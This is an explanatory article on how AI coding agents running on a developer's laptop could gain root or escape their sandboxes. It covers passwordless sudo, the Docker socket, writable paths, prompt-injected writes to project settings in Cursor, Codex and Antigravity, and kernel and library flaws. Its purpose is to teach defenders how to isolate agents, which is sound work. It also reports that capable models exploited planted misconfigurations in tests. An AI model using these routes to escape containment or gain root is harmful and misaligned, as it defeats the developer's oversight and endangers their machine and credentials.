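# Privilege escalation by AI agents that run on a developer's own machine

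## How an agent runs on a developer's machine, and what privilege escalation means

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and change files on a computer. Many developers run one under their own account, on the laptop they use for everything else. Privilege escalation is a computer security term for gaining rights on a system beyond those one already holds. On Linux and macOS, the most anyone can gain is the rights of root, the account that may do anything. Most writing on the subject concerns human intruders and the programs they plant, but privilege escalation is also relevant to agents because they run programs on the host, the developer's own computer and operating system, alongside everything else there. Whether an agent could turn that access into full control of the machine, and whether a separate environment would stop it, depends on how the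 operating system divides rights among the programs it runs.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, divides an agent into a model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness runs a loop. It sends the model the task and the conversation so far, the model replies with an action such as reading a file or running a command, and the harness carries out the action and sends back the result. The smallest harness in the study, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, a command shell. The model usually runs on its vendor's servers, so only the harness and whatever it starts run on the developer's machine.

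### One session on a Linux laptop

A developer might ask an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the test and the code it tests, finds that the project needs a package that isn't installed, installs it from a public registry, then runs the build and the test again. For now, this example assumes that nothing isolates the agent from the host.

Each of these actions is carried out by a process, a running program with its own memory and identifying number. Every process also has a user ID, which identifies the account it acts for, and the IDs of that account's groups. A child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*. The developer's terminal starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, and the shell starts the package installer and the compiler, so all of them run under the developer's user ID. Any installation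 script that a stranger wrote into the package runs under it too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which describes how the company isolates its agents, estimates that developers accept the risk of running such scripts several times a week.

The IDs matter because the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses them to enforce permissions on every program. To read the disk or open a network connection, a process has to make a system call, which the Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Programs usually make system calls through C library functions, which often do little more than put the arguments where the kernel reads them and pass on the request. The kernel then checks the process's IDs against the permissions on the requested resource. The developer owns the test file, so the agent can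 open it. If the build tried to overwrite a file in the system's library directory, which root owns, the kernel would refuse.

A root process, meaning one whose effective user ID (the one that counts for permissions) is 0, bypasses all of these checks, according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. Since version 2.2, Linux has also split root's power into units, known as capabilities, that a process can hold separately. One lets a process load code into the kernel, another lets it read the memory of any other process, and a third lets it switch off the kernel's audit log. The broadest, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations that it can plausibly be called "the new root", according to the same manual page. An agent that gained only this capability on the host would already have most of root's power.

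*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, lists the protections that ordinary accounts can rely on. One user can keep files, memory, running processes and messages between programs private from another. No ordinary user may alter the kernel's settings or memory, or crash the machine. These guarantees separate accounts from one another, but an unsandboxed agent runs inside the developer's account, so it can read the developer's source code, notes and keys without violating any of them. Much of the damage an agent could do therefore needs no privilege escalation. Escalating to root would also give it control over other users' files, the system's own programs, the kernel, and the logs that might otherwise have recorded what it did.

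### How an ordinary account sets privileged code running

Someone who never logs in as root still triggers code that runs as root many times a day, through setuid programs and background services. Both normally depend on shared libraries.

A shared library is a file of ready-made code that many programs load when they run. The C library is one, and nearly every program on the laptop uses it. When the agent starts the compiler, the kernel replaces the program in the process with the compiler, and a small helper program called the dynamic linker finds and loads the libraries the compiler needs. The Linux man-pages' *ld.so(8)* gives the search order. If the compiler identifies a library by its path, the linker takes the file at that path. If it gives only a name, the linker looks in directories written into the compiler's program file and in directories the user has listed in an environment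 variable. Which of these comes first depends on how the compiler's builder recorded the directories in the program file. The linker then checks a cache file of libraries found earlier, and last the system's default directories, /lib and /usr/lib.

The C library is usually in a directory that root owns. The agent's compiler, the developer's editor and the services running as root all load the same file, and they share one copy of its contents, which the Linux kernel keeps in memory in its page cache.

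A user who points the linker to a different library normally affects only programs that run with that user's own rights, so the user gains little. A setuid program, however, runs with its owner's rights, often root's, whoever starts it. The standard example is the program for changing a password, since only root may write to the file that holds the passwords. According to the Linux man-pages' *execve* (2026), a mark on the program's file, the setuid bit, makes the kernel change the process's effective user ID to that of the file's owner. The real user ID, which records whose process it is, stays the developer's. When the owner is root, the process has root's rights but takes input from an ordinary user. If the linker still searched directories chosen by that user, anyone could run their own code as root. The linker therefore switches to a secure-execution mode, in which it ignores those directories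 and removes the variables that name them before the program can read them. The kernel ignores the setuid bit on scripts, on disks that an administrator has mounted with setuid programs disabled, and in any process with the no_new_privs attribute, which a sandbox can set.

A background service is a process that the system starts, often at boot, and that waits for requests. Several on a typical laptop run as root because they install system software, configure the network or mount disks. A user's process keeps its own ID when it sends a request to one of these services. The service decides whether to act on the request, so security depends heavily on the service's checks. Some root services instead create a child process, switch it to an ordinary user's ID and run a program in it. From Linux 2.6 to 3.0, that switch could fail if the user already had too many processes, and a service that did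 not check whether it had succeeded would continue as root. The kernel's developers changed this behaviour in version 3.1 because, according to the Linux man-pages, failing to check had too often led to security holes.

### What counts as local privilege escalation

Local privilege escalation means gaining more rights, usually root's, from an ordinary account already held on the machine. *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation*, an entry in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue, covers programming errors in a program, a service, or the operating system or kernel itself. On the laptop, these would be flaws in a setuid program, a root service, or the kernel code behind a system call.

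Privilege escalation does not always require a software flaw. MITRE D3FEND's *Privilege Escalation* also counts misconfigurations, whereas the kernel's developers do not treat anything a user does with privileges granted by an administrator as a vulnerability. The difference is mostly one of purpose, since a kernel developer has to know whether there is a bug to fix, while someone deciding how to run an agent wants to know whether it can become root. The wider definition is more useful for the second purpose, because an agent can become root on a laptop that grants root without a password as surely as it can through a kernel flaw. Flaws matter most on a properly configured machine, where exploiting one may be a necessary step, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* (2021). Being root inside a user namespace, a Linux feature that gives a process its own set of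 account numbers, does not count as privilege escalation, because those powers hold only within a limited area.

Local escalation differs from breaking into a machine from outside, though people sometimes confuse the two. Vulnerability scores separate them by the attacker's route. In the scoring terms that Google Cloud uses, the possible attackers on a network flaw may extend "up to and including the entire Internet", while an attacker exploits a local flaw through the ability to read, write or execute on the machine. An intruder who breaks in from outside may gain only the account of a web server or a careless employee. Local escalation starts from that kind of access, and a firewall does little against it.

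Privilege escalation is also confused with leaving a sandbox. A sandbox holds a process to less than its account would allow, so a process that gets out may only recover the account's normal rights. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the restrictions on each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command unsandboxed. This is a serious escape, but the command runs as the developer, not as root. A process can also become root inside an isolated environment and remain confined there. A single kernel flaw may allow both escape and root access, and catalogue text published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense also counts moving from a container or virtual machine onto its host as exploitation for privilege escalation. When an incident report mentions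 "escape" or "root access", it helps to check which machine and which account it means.

A human attacker normally needs a foothold before escalating privileges, which means being able to run code on the machine with an ordinary account's rights. Attackers get one by stealing a password, tricking an employee or exploiting a server, and many attacks stop at this stage. A developer gives an agent this foothold on purpose. Claude Code has access to the user's files, shell and network because Anthropic considers a coding agent of limited use without them. The agent therefore starts in the same position as the attacker kernel developers plan for. *Kernel Self-Protection*, in the Linux kernel documentation, takes as its worst case an unprivileged local attacker who can read and write the kernel's memory.

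An agent in that position will try to escalate its privileges only if something leads it to, whether its own pursuit of a task, a user's request, or prompt injection, in which an agent reads hidden instructions in a file or web page and follows them as if its user had given them. But its presence weakens the usual reason for treating local flaws as less urgent than remote ones, which is that only trusted people have accounts on the machine. The agent runs commands on the laptop all day, and it chooses some of them after reading text from strangers.

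### Three arrangements

A developer can run the agent directly on the host, put it in an OS-level sandbox, or run its programs in a virtual machine. These options differ mainly in what the agent's programs share with the host.

| Arrangement | Kernel that handles the programs' system calls | System libraries the programs load | Host files the programs can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | The host's | The host's | Anything the developer's account can change |
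| OS-level sandbox | The host's | The host's, read-only | The project folder and any others the developer opens |
| Virtual machine | Its own | Its own copies | The shared project folder |

The laptop session above had no sandbox. Pi, one of the agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined, also has no sandbox, and its built-in tools run with the full permissions of whoever started it. Other agents ask the user before they act. At launch, Claude Code could read freely but needed approval to write, run shell commands or access the network. Approval affects which commands run but doesn't change the permissions they run with, so an agent that asks for approval but has no sandbox still belongs in this row.

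An OS-level sandbox is a set of restrictions that the host's kernel places on a process. On Linux, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a tool named bubblewrap to make the whole filesystem read-only for its commands, except for chosen folders, and to cut off the network. In the laptop session, the agent could still read the test, use the installed compiler and build inside the project folder. It would need some network access to install the missing package, and a system-wide install would fail. This kind of sandbox is appealing because the developer's existing setup keeps working and there is no second system to start. However, although read-only access to a library stops a program from overwriting it through the normal file permissions, the program still loads and runs the library's code, and its permitted system calls still go to the host's kernel.

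A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel and files, and a microVM is a small one that starts quickly. Software on the host called a hypervisor runs the virtual machine and controls its access to the real hardware. Anthropic built Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, around a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, filesystem and process table. Only two parts of the host are visible inside it, the workspace folder that the user picks and a configuration folder. In such a setup, the agent from the laptop session could install the package system-wide, even as root, without changing the host's system directories, because the compiler, package manager and C library it uses all belong to the virtual machine. Becoming root there would still help an attacker, since Anthropic expects only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms to survive it, the two that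 the virtual machine's own kernel does not enforce. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop back to the host, after startup failures had made the whole product unusable, but kept code execution inside the virtual machine. Assessing the risk of escalation therefore requires knowing where the commands run, which may not be where the harness runs.

Containers fall between the last two rows of the table. A container is an isolated set of processes with its own file tree that still uses the host's kernel. It usually has its own C library, so an agent inside it can't exploit a flaw that exists only in the host's copy, but may be able to exploit one in the kernel.

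macOS also has root, setuid programs and a shared kernel, but the kernel is Apple's and the sandbox is Apple's Seatbelt. Windows has no setuid programs, and its nearest equivalent to root is the SYSTEM account, under which many services run. Codex's sandbox on Windows uses restricted tokens, which are cut-down versions of the record of rights that Windows attaches to each process. Both systems can host a Linux virtual machine, macOS through Apple's Virtualization framework and Windows through a Microsoft component called HCS. Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac or a Windows laptop they normally run inside such a virtual machine and share its kernel, not the host's.

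## Listing what the agent can reach, and the settings that already give it root

Judging any of the three arrangements starts with listing what the agent's programs share with the host. For each item, it helps to ask whether the agent can read it, whether the agent can change it, and who later runs it with more rights than the agent has. Read access is enough to steal a key and write access is enough to ruin a file, but escalation depends mostly on who runs the item later. If the agent can change a program that root will start, it doesn't have to gain any rights itself, because root will run the changed program.

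Which programs and accounts have more rights than the agent depends on whether it runs in a sandbox. An agent with no sandbox already has the developer's rights, so on most laptops only root has more. If the agent runs in an OS-level sandbox, the developer's editor, which runs outside it, also has more rights than the agent. The list also has to include the groups of the account that runs the agent's commands, including memberships the developer may have set up years ago and forgotten.

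### The inventory

The home directory is the best place to start, since it usually holds the most valuable files. With no sandbox, the agent can read and change all of it. The *Security Model* documentation for jai, a Linux sandboxing tool from Stanford, lists SSH keys, API tokens, browser data and credential files among the things a process running as the user can read. A sandbox may leave them readable. In jai's casual mode, the agent's changes to the home directory go into a separate layer, so the originals survive. The agent can still read everything except files the settings hide by name. An editor's backup copy of a hidden file has a different name, so it stays readable. jai's strict mode runs the agent under a separate account with an empty home directory, and the kernel's ordinary permission checks keep the agent out of files only the developer may read.

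ai-jail, an open-source wrapper for coding agents that uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, takes another approach. On Linux it gives the agent an empty home directory and adds selected folders to it. It leaves out SSH and AWS keys, but it lets the agent write to folders where many programs keep their settings and caches, and some of those programs also run outside the sandbox. Environment variables, the named values that a process inherits from its parent, often contain tokens as well. ai-jail passes them on by default, while jai removes those whose names look like secrets.

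The agent has to read installed programs and libraries to use them. Root owns most of these on a well-configured Linux laptop, so even an unsandboxed agent can't change them, and ai-jail makes the system directories read-only as well. An unsandboxed agent can change programs that the developer installed under their own account, and it could gain root if root ever runs one of them. The agent could also gain root through a flaw in a library that root loads, without changing the file.

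A service socket is an endpoint, often visible as a file, through which one program sends requests to another. A sandbox that limits which files the agent can write doesn't limit what a service does for the agent, so the list should include the account each service runs under and what it will do for a caller. For example, ai-jail has an option, off by default, that exposes the developer's service manager, which an agent could use to start programs outside the sandbox. On the X display system, a program with display access can read the clipboard and send keystrokes to other windows, according to jai's documentation, and one of those windows could be an unsandboxed terminal. jai hides the folder that holds many such sockets, while ai-jail exposes it by default on Linux so that programs can open windows.

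The agent needs to read and change the project files to do its job. These may include files of passwords and keys, which ai-jail can hide if the user names them. The host's editor, version control and build tools also read the project folder. A sandboxed agent's system calls still reach the kernel, so ai-jail's documentation puts kernel escapes out of scope and recommends a disposable virtual machine for unknown malware.

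| Shared thing | No sandbox | OS-level sandbox | Virtual machine | Who may later run it or act on it with more rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home directory and credentials | Read and change | Read most of it with some tools, little with others; change only what the tool opens | Neither, unless the developer shares it | The developer's shell and desktop programs; root, when the developer uses sudo |
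| Installed programs and libraries | Read; change those the developer's account can write to | Read | Its own copies only | Root services, setuid programs, an administrator using sudo |
| Service sockets | Connect to any that the developer can | Connect to those the sandbox leaves open | Its own services, plus any host socket passed in | The service behind the socket, sometimes as root |
| Project files | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change the shared folder | The host's editor, Git and build tools |
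| Host's kernel | Make any system call open to the account | Make the system calls the sandbox permits | Reach it only through the hypervisor | The kernel itself, with full rights |

Several entries in this table can give root without any software flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports that exploiting these settings takes little skill and that capable models have already exploited misconfigurations planted in test containers.

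### Sudo without a password

Sudo is a setuid program that runs commands as root for users permitted by its configuration file. It normally requires the user's own password, which the agent doesn't have. An administrator can turn off this requirement to save typing on a machine that only one person uses. An unsandboxed agent on that machine can then run as root any command the file allows, which is often every command.

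Requiring a password leaves a smaller opening, because sudo doesn't ask again for some minutes after a correct one. MITRE's *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism* explains that malware can watch for this period and use sudo while it lasts. Since Sierra, macOS has by default limited the login to the terminal session where the user typed the password. This helps if the agent runs in a different session, but may not if the developer types the password in the same session that the agent's commands use.

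Trail of Bits' *Our audit of Homebrew* (2024), a security review of a widely used macOS package manager, found that a package could escalate privileges through a sudo login that the user had already activated. An agent doing a routine install could therefore give a stranger's code root if it installs the wrong package soon after its user has typed the password. MITRE advises requiring a password every time and setting the period for which sudo remembers a login to zero. An OS-level sandbox that sets the no_new_privs attribute closes this route, because sudo then can't become root.

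Attackers already look for passwordless sudo. Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that copies itself), spreads through packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. It runs from a package's installation script, so it would also run if an agent installed the package. Calvin So found in *Shai-Hulud 2.0* that the November 2025 version tests whether it can use sudo without a password. The worm also tries to reach root through Docker.

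### The Docker socket

Docker is a common program for running containers. On Linux, its background service, the daemon, normally runs as root and takes requests through a socket. A user can ask the daemon to start a container that includes any folder from the host, and the daemon doesn't limit what the container may do to the files in it. Anyone who can send the daemon requests can therefore change any file on the machine, including files that only root may write. For this reason, Docker, the company, advises that only trusted users should control the daemon.

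By default, only root can use the Docker socket. Developers who don't want to type sudo before every Docker command add themselves to a group named docker, which Docker warns grants root-level privileges. Every process in the developer's login session can then use the socket, including an agent started there. Leaving the group doesn't affect processes that are already running, so the developer has to log out fully before the change takes effect.

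Docker also documents a compromise in which the developer stays out of the group and types a group password to open a shell that can use Docker. Other programs in the session then have no standing access. Docker says this isn't a security boundary against malicious code running as the same user, because the code can change the user's shell settings or scripts and wait for the developer to type the password. For stronger isolation, Docker recommends rootless mode, in which the daemon runs without root privileges, or running Docker in a virtual machine.

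A sandbox can expose the socket as well. Until July 2026, ai-jail passed it through by default for convenience, which gave root to the programs it was supposed to confine. An agent that used the socket could get around the hidden home directory, the blocked paths and the Landlock rules. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), by the tool's developer, describes the change that made access opt-in with an explicit warning.

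On a Mac, root in a container doesn't give root on the host because, as Docker explains, Docker Desktop runs its daemon and the containers in the same Linux virtual machine. The program that shares the Mac's files with containers runs as the developer, so containers can reach only files that the developer could already open. An unsandboxed agent therefore gains little from the Docker socket on a Mac, but a sandboxed agent may gain a lot, because the developer can open many files that the sandbox protects.

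Some agents need to build and run containers. Docker offers a microVM for this, with its own kernel and daemon. Docker is describing its own product, but the reasoning applies to any virtual machine whose daemon can access only the host files the developer shares.

### Directories that the developer can change and root runs code from

When someone types a program's name, the shell looks through a list of directories, called the search path, and runs the first match. If the developer's account can write to a directory early in the list, the agent could put a program there under the name of a system tool. The agent gains no extra privileges as long as only the developer's account runs that program. But if an administrator, who on a laptop is usually the developer, later runs the tool through sudo, the substitute runs as root. Libraries carry the same risk if the agent can change a directory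 from which a program running as root loads them.

Homebrew is the main example on macOS. It installs programs without root, so it needs a directory that the user's account can write to. On older Macs it used /usr/local and had users change that directory's ownership. Applehelpwriter's *how Homebrew invites users to get pwned* (2018) objected that Apple never intended ordinary programs to write there, and that a program in that directory could impersonate a system tool further down the search path. On Macs with Apple's own processors, Homebrew moved to /opt/homebrew, which the user's account can still write to and which is usually on the search path. According to *macOS privilege escalation*, a guide for security testers, sudo keeps the user's search path on macOS, unlike on many Linux distributions.

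Code can run as root without a person launching it. macOS runs maintenance scripts as root every day, week and month, and it used to look for some of them in a folder inside /usr/local. *Beyond the good ol' LaunchAgents*, by theevilbit, recounts that on a Mac with Homebrew, any process with an administrator's ordinary rights could create that folder and add a script. The default configuration of macOS didn't have this problem, and Apple fixed it in Big Sur 11.5 by running each script as its owner. The general risk remains, and John Britton, Workbrew's chief executive, still included writable install paths among the routes to local privilege escalation in *Hacking Homebrew and How to Defend your Macs*, a talk to Mac administrators.

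A developer can check a machine for this by comparing the directories the agent can write to with those from which root loads programs, scripts or libraries. Any overlap is a possible route to root. An OS-level sandbox normally removes the overlap by making those directories read-only to the agent, but the overlap returns if the developer makes Homebrew's directory writable so that the agent can install packages.

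### Project files that the host trusts later

A sandboxed agent can also affect the host through files it has permission to change. Suppose the agent from the laptop session can write only in the project folder. Besides source code, that folder holds settings for the developer's tools, such as which Python interpreter the editor uses, which tasks run when the folder opens, and which programs Git starts at certain moments. A hidden instruction in a package's documentation leads the agent to change one of these settings. The agent's process stays inside the sandbox, but the developer's editor runs outside it. When the editor reads the setting an hour later, it starts the program named there with the developer's full rights.

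Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent, had a flaw of this kind in versions before 2.5. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), a prompt-injected agent could write commands into a project's Git settings, and Git would later run them outside the sandbox with no action from the user. Cursor fixed the flaw by February 2026.

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Pillar Security published seven more findings, which affected four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, Google's terminal agent Gemini CLI, and Google's code editor Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load, scan or treat as safe, without breaking the sandbox itself.

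| Product | What let the agent's influence out | Type of failure | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | A Seatbelt profile that allowed every operation it didn't list | Incomplete denylist | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity as hard to exploit |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The Docker socket | Privileged service outside the sandbox | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI paid for the report but called it informational; the Gemini CLI team considered the risk documented |
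| Cursor | A project's Python interpreter, which an editor extension ran | Project settings that are really code | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git data under an unexpected directory name | Project settings that are really code | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A file of commands to run when the agent finishes a turn | Project settings that are really code | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | A file of editor tasks that the host later ran | Project settings that are really code | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity as hard to exploit |
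| Codex | A Git command that the tool approved by name, whatever its arguments | Unsafe list of safe commands | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a payment for a high-severity bug |

The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates the severity of Cursor's flaw with end-of-turn commands at 8.5 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-48124*, 2026). The commands ran with the user's rights and could persist from one turn to the next. Pillar Security's *The hook was already in the workspace* concludes that whether an agent can write a file matters less than whether anything outside the sandbox will later execute it. This also applies to virtual machines. If the developer opens the shared project folder in an editor on the host, the editor will read whatever the agent wrote there, even though the virtual machine has a separate kernel.

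The vendors disagreed most about Docker. Cohen and colleagues list that finding as fixed, but Lisichkin (2026) reports in *One Docker socket to rule them all* that only Cursor changed its product. OpenAI agreed that Codex wasn't supposed to allow the escape, but declined to treat it as a flaw in the default sandbox because the current permissions deny access to such sockets unless the user's profile allows it. Lisichkin's demonstrations needed network access, which the user had to turn on in both Cursor and Codex, but a developer whose agent installs packages will often do so. The demonstrations also gave the agents explicit instructions, so they are better evidence about the sandboxes than about how often prompt injection would succeed.

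The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google didn't patch either of the Antigravity findings. Google argued that an attacker would have to get the developer to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. But developers often open strangers' repositories, and a trust prompt is only useful if nothing runs before the user answers it. In versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111, a project's code could run before the user answered, as Rashidi notes.

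Denylists generally have a poor record. Rashidi cites an experiment that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code on GitHub and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Those lists filter commands, while Antigravity's profile filters operating-system features, so the percentages don't apply directly. But both approaches require the list's writer to think of every dangerous case in advance.

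Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handoff on developers' machines, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem. Still, Cursor and OpenAI accepted several of the reports and changed their products. As Pillar describes them, the escapes give an agent the developer's rights but don't directly make it root. On a Linux laptop where Docker's daemon runs as root, an open Docker socket would give the agent both the developer's rights and root access.

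### How much root adds on a one-person computer

An agent's ability to get root arguably doesn't matter much on a laptop with one user. Without root, an unsandboxed agent can already copy or delete the source code, the keys to other machines and the browser's logged-in sessions. Root adds control of the operating system, which the developer can reinstall in an afternoon.

The Shai-Hulud worm gives this argument some support, because nothing in Datadog Security Labs' account of the attack, *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025), requires root. Datadog found the November 2025 version in 796 packages, which together had more than 20 million weekly downloads. The worm collected credentials from files and cloud services and published them in public repositories. It used stolen npm tokens to infect up to 100 of a victim's own packages, and if it could neither spread nor send out data, it tried to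 delete the home directory. It also installed, in a folder in the home directory, GitHub's software for running jobs remotely, which gave the attacker a way back in. Datadog estimated that over 500 GitHub users had lost data, and considered that a lower bound.

The worm still tried to get root, and the other steps in So's analysis suggest why. It replaced the machine's DNS settings, which determine where network names lead, and cleared the firewall's rules for outgoing traffic. On a machine with strict rules, clearing them could let stolen data leave. MITRE's *Shai-Hulud* (2026) places the DNS change on automated build machines, so that change is weaker evidence about laptops. But a work laptop often has monitoring software that the employer runs as root so that the user can't turn it off. A process with only the developer's rights can't turn it off either, though one with root's rights often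 can.

Root also makes an intruder harder to remove. A process with an ordinary account's rights can leave things behind only where that account can write, and an administrator can search those places with tools the process couldn't alter. A process with root can change the startup services, the system's programs and the tools someone would use to look for changes, although macOS protects some system files even from root. Reinstalling the operating system would remove most such changes, but the developer would first have to learn that it was necessary.

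Access to other accounts can matter even on a one-person computer, because a careful developer may have created a second account for the agent, as jai's strict mode does. Root would then give the agent the developer's files. The argument that root adds little holds only if the agent starts with everything the developer has. A more restrictive sandbox increases what the agent would gain from root on the host.

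Root on the host can also defeat any sandbox that the same kernel enforces, by loading code into the kernel or starting new processes without the restrictions. A process that becomes root inside the sandbox may still be blocked from doing either, but the Docker daemon isn't, because it runs outside the sandbox. On a Linux laptop, one open Docker socket can therefore undo all the protection of a sandbox that hides the keys in the developer's home directory. If the agent has no sandbox, it can already read those keys, which makes them a more urgent concern than root.

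## When a shared library or the shared kernel gives a way to root

On a laptop with none of these settings, an agent usually needs a software flaw to become root. Most flaws in shared libraries don't help with this, although a typical machine has hundreds of these libraries and developers regularly report new flaws in them. Library code runs with the rights of the process that loads it, so exploiting a flaw inside the agent's own process gives the agent no new rights.

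Suppose the library that decodes images has a memory error that lets a malformed picture take over any program that opens it. If the agent opens the picture, whoever made it can run code with the developer's rights, or with narrower rights if the agent is in a sandbox. The developer has good reason to worry about a stranger running code on the machine, but the agent gains no new rights, because it could already run any command with those rights. It also gains none by changing the library in its own memory. All processes share one copy of the library's contents in the page cache, but when a process modifies part of the library, the kernel gives it a private copy of that part and the others keep the original.

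A shared library can give the agent a way to root in three cases: a setuid program loads a flawed library, a root service loads one and acts on input from the agent, or the agent can change code that privileged processes run. A scan that lists outdated libraries doesn't separate these cases from harmless ones, so judging a library flaw requires finding out which privileged processes load the library and what input the agent can give them.

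### Setuid programs

The C library matters most here, because nearly every setuid program loads it. In October 2023, the security company Qualys disclosed a flaw in the dynamic linker, which on most Linux systems is part of the GNU C Library, or glibc. Abbasi (2023), in *CVE-2023-4911*, identifies it as a buffer overflow, in which the linker writes past the end of the memory reserved for data from an environment variable that lets users tune the library's behaviour. An overflow gives the agent no extra rights when it starts a compiler, because the linker then runs with the developer's rights. But when anyone starts a setuid program that root owns, the linker runs as root before the program itself begins. Secure-execution mode is meant to protect setuid programs from a user's environment variables, but here the linker itself mishandled one.

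Qualys used the flaw to become root on the default installations of three widely used distributions (packaged versions of Linux): Debian 12 and 13, Ubuntu 22.04 and 23.04, and Fedora 37 and 38. An attacker needed only an ordinary account and a setuid program they could run. The flaw had been in glibc since April 2021. Alpine Linux was not affected because it uses a different C library.

A privileged program can also load the wrong library, in which case the library itself needs no flaw. Sudo had an error of this kind in versions 1.9.14 to 1.9.17. In the notice *CVE-2025-32463*, sudo's maintainer, Miller (2025), traces it to an option for running a command with a different root directory, the folder that a process treats as the top of the file tree. A change to sudo had made it look up files in the directory the user named while it was still checking whether that user had permission to run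 anything. Sudo was already running as root, and the contents of the directory could make it load a library of the user's choosing. The attack worked even for accounts that sudo's configuration file didn't list, so developers who had restricted sudo were exposed too. Version 1.9.17p1 reversed the change. Miller plans to remove the option because it is error-prone and few people seem to use it.

### What no_new_privs prevents

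Both attacks depend on the kernel raising a process's rights when it starts a setuid program. A sandbox can prevent this with the no_new_privs attribute, available since Linux 3.5. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, a process with this attribute can't gain the right to do anything new by starting a program. This applies to both the setuid bit and capabilities attached to a program's file. Any process can set the attribute on itself, its children inherit it, and no process can remove it. Code that takes over sudo inside such a sandbox therefore gets only the developer's rights.

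The kernel's developers wanted a general rule because the earlier protections each covered a special case. One of them is secure-execution mode. Another is the ban on ordinary processes changing their root directory, since a process that did so could then start a setuid program and have it read a false password file. Sudo's flaw in effect lifted that ban for the user. The no_new_privs attribute also makes it safe for ordinary users to install seccomp filters, which are rules about the system calls a process may make. A filter stays in force when the process starts another program, so without no_new_privs a user could interfere with a setuid program by blocking some of its calls.

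The attribute doesn't affect privilege changes that happen without starting a program. For instance, a process can still receive an open file from another process and use whatever access comes with it. The attribute also doesn't affect processes outside the sandbox. The developer's editor and terminal run under the same user ID without it, so an agent that changes a project setting, as in the Cursor flaws, could get the editor to start a program that also lacks the attribute and can attack setuid programs. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an account is safe from direct attacks on setuid programs only if everything running under it has the attribute.

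### Root services

Root services get their rights when the system starts them, so an attribute on the agent's process doesn't reduce what they can do. One such service, udisks, comes with most Linux distributions and lets users mount and manage disks. It does much of this work through the libblockdev library.

Qualys' *CVE-2025-6019* (2025) describes a missing restriction in libblockdev. A disk image supplied by a user might contain a setuid program marked as owned by root, so udisks normally mounts such images with setuid programs disabled. During one maintenance operation, libblockdev mounted them without that restriction, and a user could become root by running a setuid program they had put in the image. The flaw was dangerous because udisks ran the library as root and accepted requests from ordinary users. An agent that loaded libblockdev in its own process would gain nothing, because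 the library would have no right to mount anything there.

Udisks relies on another service, polkit, to decide which requests to allow. Polkit gives more permissions to someone sitting at the computer than to someone logged in over a network, and the attack required those extra permissions. Qualys therefore paired it with a second flaw, in openSUSE Leap 15 and SUSE Linux Enterprise 15, that let a remote user pass as one who was physically present. An agent on a laptop doesn't need the second flaw, because its processes normally belong to the session of the developer sitting at the computer, and polkit treats their requests as the developer's. According to *Fixes available for local privilege escalation vulnerability in libblockdev using udisks* (ebarretto, 2025), default Ubuntu installations had only the libblockdev flaw. That flaw alone would have been enough for an agent on a laptop to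 gain root.

Abbasi (2025) reports in *Qualys TRU Uncovers Chained LPE* that Qualys's attack worked on Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora and openSUSE Leap 15. Abbasi recommends patching and changing polkit's rules so that modifying a disk requires an administrator's password. The attack ended with the user running a setuid program. In a sandbox, no_new_privs would have stopped that program from gaining root privileges, but a flaw in another root service might let an attacker run code as root directly. A sandbox protects better if it also blocks the sockets through which the agent could reach such services.

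### The page cache, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

An attacker may be able to exploit a kernel flaw without a setuid program or a service, because every program makes system calls and the kernel carries them out with full rights. Two flaws disclosed in the spring of 2026, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, are especially relevant to agents. They let an ordinary user change code that other processes run, even when the user had permission only to read it.

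When a program reads a file, the kernel copies its contents from disk into memory in blocks called pages and keeps them in the page cache. The next process that reads or runs the file gets the same pages. If a process changes the file in the normal way, the kernel updates the cached pages, marks them as changed and later writes them to disk. File permissions and read-only mounts both work by making the kernel reject write requests. They don't protect the cached pages from a bug in another part of the kernel that has access to them.

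Copy Fail was a mistake of this kind in the kernel's encryption code. Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, traces it to several changes that were each harmless on their own. An encryption method added in 2011 used its output area for temporary work, and after a revision in 2015 it wrote four bytes past the end of that area. Also in 2015, the kernel began letting ordinary programs pass a file's cached pages to the encryption code as input without copying them. An optimisation in 2017 then made input and output use the same memory, so the four stray bytes could land in the cached copy of a file. The user could choose which readable file to change, where to change it, and what to write there.

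Because the kernel didn't mark the page as changed, the file on disk stayed the same. Security tools that compare files on disk with known good versions found nothing, and a restart removed the change. Until then, any process that read or ran the file got the altered version. If the file was a setuid program, the user could run it to become root.

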